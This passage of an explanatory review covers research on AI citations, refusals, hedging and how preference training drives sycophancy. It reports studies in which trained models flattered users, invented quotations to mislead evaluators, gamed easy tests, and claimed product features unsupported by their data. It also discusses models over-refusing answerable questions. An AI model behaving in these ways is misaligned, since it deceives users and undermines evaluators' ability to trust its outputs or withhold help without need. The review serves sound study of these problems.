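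They also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for query wording and each person's habits, but this doesn't prove that the summaries caused them. The 1% could be slightly too low, since it includes only the first three sources. Chapekis and colleagues collected the summaries in April, and some of the sources may have changed by then.

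Studies that ask people to rate answers find more checking.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 adults using Google as usual | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations and rated their trust | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging accuracy | Moving the mouse over a reference | At most about 22% |
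| Ouyang and Narechania | The same students | Clicking on a reference | At most about 12% |

Hovering over a link may reveal only its address or a short preview, so it's a much weaker check than reading the page. The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, but they mostly didn't open the references and gave most chatbots more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. With so few students, the exact rates are uncertain, but the general pattern matches the experiment on appropriate reliance, where people clicked sources far more often when they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher.

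Not checking a citation is often reasonable. Someone settling a trivia question loses little if the answer is wrong, while a mistake about medication could be dangerous. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people read pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one needed a citation more. They chose medical sentences over those from each of the seven other categories, between 57% and 76% of the time.

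*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite sources for longer, more complex and riskier questions, so people with the most reason to check an answer were more likely to get one without sources.

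## Would users rather have a wrong answer than no answer?

People seem to find a wrong answer more satisfying than a refusal, at least if nobody tells them it's wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, an online experiment with 599 adults in the US.

Each participant read a reply to each of 18 everyday questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink or what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, some true and some deliberately false. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with the rest split evenly between true and false answers. Some refusals gave no reason ("I'm unable to answer that question"), while others added that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

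After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| What the AI did | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refused | 3.78 | 2.97 | none |
| Refused twice, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Refused twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Refused four times, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Refused four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

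Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.9).

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues attribute this to how often the AI refused. Repetition could also explain it. People who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice in almost the same words, so the reasons may have seemed canned.

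### Did people prefer answers they knew were wrong?

The ratings don't show that participants preferred answers they knew were wrong. The false answers had an average accuracy rating of 3.1, just above the middle of the scale, so on average participants thought they were partly right. The average also combines people who spotted an error with people who believed the answer.

Suppose that participants spotted a share $q$ of the false answers and disliked those as much as a bare refusal, but were as satisfied with the rest as with true answers. For the group that saw two bare refusals, this gives

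$$3.75\,(1-q) + 1.23\,q = 2.98,$$

so $q \approx 0.31$. In Nahar's 2024 experiment on detecting hallucinations, people spotted between a quarter and a half of them, so 31% is realistic. The accuracy ratings fit too, if participants gave the errors they spotted about 1.2 for accuracy and the others the same as true answers. The averages are therefore consistent with people liking a known error no more than a refusal. They're also consistent with people liking it more. The data are public, so someone could check by looking only at the false answers that participants rated 1 or 2 for accuracy.

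The experiment's design also put refusals at a disadvantage in other ways. Participants were asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", which almost guarantees a low score for a reply that doesn't contain one. Any current assistant should be able to answer the questions used, so a refusal would have looked like incompetence rather than caution. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and got the same payment whatever they believed afterwards, so they had nothing to lose from a false answer. The refusals offered no other help, not even a suggestion of where to look.

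Participants viewed refusals more favourably when Nahar and colleagues asked about them directly. They mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.12 out of 5), and were neutral on whether they'd rather have some answer than none (3.03). The paper marks the first item as reverse-scored, so this reading holds only if 4.12 is the average before reversal.

### Refusals and opinions of the AI

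Sometimes refusing to answer didn't make the AI's other answers more believable, as it might have if refusals made the AI seem more careful. Participants rated true and false answers as about equally accurate whether or not the AI ever refused, and they didn't think an AI that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it gave.

Participants in this experiment were right not to give the AI more credit for refusing. Nahar and colleagues rotated the refusals across questions, so they didn't depend on whether the AI could answer correctly, and half of its remaining answers were still false. An agent that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time, but users would need a way to find out that its other answers were reliable.

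Refusals had little effect on people's overall opinion of the AI, measured by combining 13 ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The AI that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average for the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). A developer who looked only at ratings of single replies would therefore overestimate how much an occasional refusal harms the product's reputation.

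The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, who like definite answers and dislike uncertainty. Those one standard deviation above average in this need rated the AI that never refused to answer 0.41 points higher than the AIs that did refuse. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. False answers may therefore be most likely to mislead the people who most want an answer.

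Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 when the AI never refused and 3.21 when it refused twice with a reason, a barely significant difference ($p = 0.049$). The two refusals replaced one true and one false answer. If both had replaced false answers, as a developer would hope, the average would have been about 3.26, still slightly below 3.38.

### When a wrong answer costs money

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what people do with wrong answers when mistakes cost them money. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in all and asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

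In the fourth experiment, only some participants could ask for the model's answer. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
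| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with money at stake asked for the AI's answer less often (4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27) and got more questions right. Stakes do change behaviour, so it is fair to object that participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had nothing to lose, but the change was small. Over the six questions, people with money at stake would have lost an average of about 3 cents without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

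The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the third experiment, people without money at stake rated their confidence in their answers at 76 out of 100 if they could ask the AI and 30 if they couldn't. They evidently believed many of the wrong answers, so they weren't preferring answers they knew were wrong here either.

Someone whose assistant refuses to answer is in roughly the same position as someone without an assistant. On these questions, a refusal would have left people less confident but more often right. However, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong. With a reliable model, people would probably be right more often if it answered than if it refused. Only a few cents were at stake, too.

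### Answering with a hedge

An agent has several options between a plain answer and a bare refusal. Suppose a visitor asks whether the harbour museum has a café, and the agent has only the old leaflet, which doesn't mention one.

| Option | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I'm unable to answer that question." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't answer that, because I couldn't find enough information." |
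| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but I think there's a café on the roof." |
| What the source covers | "The leaflet doesn't mention a café. It does say that entry is free on Sundays." |

The hedged answer is still ungrounded, because the leaflet doesn't mention a café. But saying "I'm not sure" may make the visitor check the answer before relying on it.

Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on this kind of wording. In September 2023, 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw an AI's answers, which were right for four of the questions. For some participants, the researchers began half of the AI's answers with a hedge, without regard to whether those answers were right.

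| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's unclear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to rely on the AI in future (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

The first-person hedge made people significantly more accurate, but also less willing to use the AI. The impersonal hedge didn't make them less willing, but its effect on accuracy wasn't significant. People who had no AI did best, most likely because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges.

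Most of the benefit came from questions the AI got wrong. Within the first-person group, people were right 52.0% of the time when a wrong answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%. The group was also right more often than the no-hedge group on answers without a hedge (73.6% compared with 63.9%). This suggests that occasional hedges made people more careful in general, which the refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have done.

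The gain may depend on the task. A later experiment, which used four-option questions and hesitant answers that pointed to a wrong option, found no improvement in accuracy.

The exact wording matters a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of people who would rely on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
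| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each one probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But an answer that only 4% of people would rely on isn't very different from a refusal. In the medical experiment, people still agreed with about 73% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, but", probably because they had to choose yes or no and would often have picked the same answer anyway.

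A hedge is most useful when the model is likely to be wrong, but current models don't reliably hedge in those cases. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models often use hedging words, but that these are a poor guide to the model's underlying certainty and may not match how people interpret them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their step-by-step explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality.

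A developer also has to decide whether to express uncertainty about a whole answer or about parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that this choice affects how much people rely on an answer and how they check it.

### Giving part of an answer

The best evidence on partial answers comes from a different kind of refusal, where the model could answer but the request might be harmful. For example, someone might ask for classic jokes to offend people. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people play users with harmless or harmful motives and rate five kinds of response.

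People liked full answers best and bare refusals least, with refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic in between. The best alternative to a full answer was a partial one, which gave general information without specifics. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The user's motive barely affected the ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched what the user had expected.

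These results don't apply directly to an agent that doesn't know the answer. Zheng and colleagues' partial answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. If an agent answered the café question this way, perhaps by remarking that many museums have somewhere to eat, the visitor might like the reply without realising that the agent didn't know the answer. People may have liked these partial answers partly because they didn't recognise them as refusals.

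An agent can instead say what the source doesn't cover and then give whatever it does cover. FaithDial's workers wrote many replies of this kind, and a model trained on them handled most unanswerable questions properly. Some evidence also suggests that people prefer this to a bare refusal. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people considered brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less relevant than denials that gave information or redirected them.

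But the extra information has to be relevant. Telling the visitor about free entry on Sundays doesn't help much if they want lunch, and suggesting they phone the museum would probably be better. None of these experiments measured whether people who got an open partial answer went on to find the right one. That would be worth testing, because the medical experiment suggests that people do well when they look things up for themselves.

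### Refusing too often

An agent can avoid nearly all false answers by refusing nearly every question, so an agent with a low rate of false answers can still be very unhelpful. *HalluLens* (2025) therefore reports three numbers for its short factual questions: how often the model refuses, how often it's wrong when it answers, and how often it's right across all questions.

According to Nahar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it attempted on one of these tests. But it refused 56.77% of the test's questions, all of which had an answer, so it could have answered at most 43.23% correctly.

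HalluLens calls these "false refusals", but the model might have answered incorrectly. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess on questions it would normally have declined, only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct. If Llama's refusals were similar, most of them prevented an error. To find out how many questions Llama would have got right, researchers would have to make it answer the ones it refused.

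Users might also react much more strongly to a model that refuses 57% of their questions. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals barely affected overall opinion, but their most cautious AI refused only 22% of the time.

Satisfaction ratings can't tell a developer where to draw the line. On a scale where a refusal with a reason scores 0 and a true answer scores 1, the ratings from the group that saw two such refusals give a false answer

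$$\frac{2.99 - 1.91}{3.77 - 1.91} \approx 0.58.$$

Ordinary accuracy tests would give a wrong answer 0, and Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule would give it a negative score. If satisfaction ratings were all that mattered, an agent should always answer, even when it's certain to be wrong. But participants gave these ratings before they could experience any consequences of believing the answer. If acting on a false answer later lowers someone's satisfaction by more than 0.58 on the same scale, they would have been better off with the refusal. A wasted trip to a café that doesn't exist could easily do that, but a mistaken belief about swallowing gum probably wouldn't.

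## What happens when models are trained on what people prefer?

Training on people's preferences can teach a model to agree with users, sound confident and make claims it has no basis for, because people often prefer replies that do these things. The strength of this effect in today's assistants is less clear, since most direct evidence comes from small or older models.

### From votes to habits

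The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version,

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Finally, developers train the language model to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

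Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this process can turn a bias in the votes into a stronger habit. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new probability of a reply is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a visitor asks whether the harbour museum has a café, and the model is equally likely to invent one or to admit that its leaflet doesn't mention one. If raters prefer the invented café 60% of the time, that answer's score is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model invents the café 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With $\beta = 5$, this rises to 88%. But if the original model invented the café 1% of the time, the stronger training raises this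 to only 7%, so errors that a model rarely makes are harder to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem covers any behaviour, including ungrounded claims. In their experiments, replies that agreed with the user often scored higher, and the size of this advantage predicted whether training made a model more sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that changes in the raters' state could bias the scores in the same way.

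### What raters missed in 2023 and 2024

The first direct evidence about raters comes from studies of long-outdated models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less, probably because they take more work to find.

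The researchers told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true number of errors, they annotated 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text, and missed more when the writing was assertive. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious replies had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may not be entirely neutral.

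Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertive wording may not have caused the higher ratings, since better replies may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues rightly call this finding preliminary, because Llama 2 is only one model and differs from the others in many ways.

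In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

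"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compares three kinds of reply to a user who believes one of 266 misconceptions: a persuasive reply that agrees, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the reply that agreed above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the reply that agreed above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

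The 95% figure overstates the preference for falsehood. Sharma and colleagues wrote the bare corrections by hand, but they selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. The comparison was therefore between a short sentence and some of the most persuasive text the system could produce. Training against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. Sycophancy was present before this training, so preference training can't be the only cause.

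### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it.

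The researchers trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one from judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
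| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people couldn't read in three minutes, so having the source was of limited use to evaluators. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the training.

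The programming result is only indirectly about preferences, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs. They instead rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote. When they rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, which isn't inevitable with reinforcement learning.

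### Claims about missing information

The evidence most closely related to grounding comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested a shopping assistant in 3,600 scenarios where a customer wanted a particular feature. The assistant had a table of product data, in effect its source, but the customer could see only the prices. Depending on the scenario, the table listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent or left it out.

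One study compared Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The figures are the share of cases in which the model told a customer that a product had a particular feature.

| What the table contained | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
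| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second row measures ungrounded claims directly. In the same cases, the share of replies that expressed uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model about this in a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its answer to estimate its belief. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims. The training had therefore probably weakened the link between what the model read in the table and what it told the customer, rather than its ability to read the table. A detector that probes the model's internal states might still catch such claims.

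In the experiment, training increased false claims more when the information was missing than when the table ruled the feature out, but the difference was modest. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used a small model and rewarded immediate satisfaction, while commercial developers combine many reward signals.

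### Training models to sound warm

A model can also become less accurate when developers change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using preference votes or a reward model.

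The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four sets of questions was between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the abstract must describe the worse cases.

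To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before the training. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

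The cause is uncertain. Warmth and agreement may often go together in the text models learn from, so that training for one also increases the other. Warmth needn't always have this effect, though. FaithDial's workers wrote replies that were both friendly and faithful, and a model trained on those replies improved in both respects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

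### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had begun validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

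The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

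This case shows that users' approval can mislead a developer both as a training signal and as a test of the resulting model. It provides much less evidence about ungrounded statements. OpenAI doesn't report whether the updated model produced more false or unsupported claims than the previous version, and a reply can encourage someone's anger without asserting any facts. Because OpenAI released several changes together, the case also can't isolate the effect of users' votes. OpenAI says only that the votes "likely" amplified the shift.

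According to the account, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress and had not let a bad result directly block a release. The company promised to change this.

### Rewarding checked answers instead

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use votes. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reward a model for replies that survive a check against web pages. Their method works as follows:

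1. They select real user requests that call for facts, search the web for each one and save up to ten relevant pages.
2. The model writes several replies to the same request.
3. For each reply, a search program picks out the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model compares the whole reply with those passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
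5. Training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

In the fifth step, each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight replies pass, those two each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six each get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model gets no signal about which reply was better.

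"I don't know" earns the same reward as a right answer, whereas the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend rewards it less than a right answer. The penalty for moving away from the original model is therefore essential. When the penalty was too weak, the model got high rewards by writing very short, uninformative replies. In theory, training multiplies the probability of every passing reply by the same factor. A model that originally gives the right answer 90% of the time and abstains 1% of the time will still nearly always answer after training. A model that is never right and abstains 5% of the time will learn to abstain.

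The check is looser than grounding because it penalizes only contradictions. A reply that invents a rooftop café still earns the full reward if the retrieved pages never mention one. For long answers, the researchers' final tests were stricter and counted any claim that the retrieved text didn't support.

They tested several rewards on Qwen3-8B. The last column is its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness.

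| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Wrong short answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions in the whole reply | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers slightly less accurate. Rewarding the share of supported claims improved accuracy but made replies less helpful, because the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements. The all-or-nothing reward avoided most of this loss. The researchers planned to stop training if any test score for general ability fell by more than 10%, which would help protect helpfulness. The score of the model rewarded for supported claims fell by 23%, so they may not have applied the rule to it.

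Biographies became much shorter after training, mostly because they contained fewer wrong claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 444 fewer wrong answers and about 24 fewer right ones. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the facts.

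### Keeping answers detailed and relevant

Another way to prevent vague or irrelevant answers is to reward several qualities at once. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, do this with

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, b,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in a reply and $F$ is the number that web search supports. The last term, $b$, is 1 if a language model judges the reply better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ setting the weights of the last two.

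Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and had GPT-4o compare its replies with the original model's. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the original more often.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
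| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training for precision and detail together produced the most accurate replies but the lowest win rate. An early version of the model showed how this can happen. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim would pass a fact-check, but the reply barely answered the question.

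Adding the relevance term fixed this but slightly lowered precision. That term is a preference judgement made by a model instead of a person, so the most balanced reward combined checked facts with a preference. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has since used both the all-or-nothing reward and one based on supported claims as baselines for its method.

Language models judged helpfulness in both of these 2025 studies, so it's unclear how people would rate the trained models. The satisfaction ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment on refusals suggest that people might rate them lower than the untrained ones. When those ratings are rescaled so that a true answer scores 1 and a refusal with a reason scores 0, a false answer scores 0.58. On that scale, Qwen's PopQA answers would average about 0.62 before the training and 0.34 after it. The ratings come from different questions, though, and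 from people who would not be harmed by believing a false answer. But if real users had the same preferences, later training the model on their votes could undo much of the improvement.
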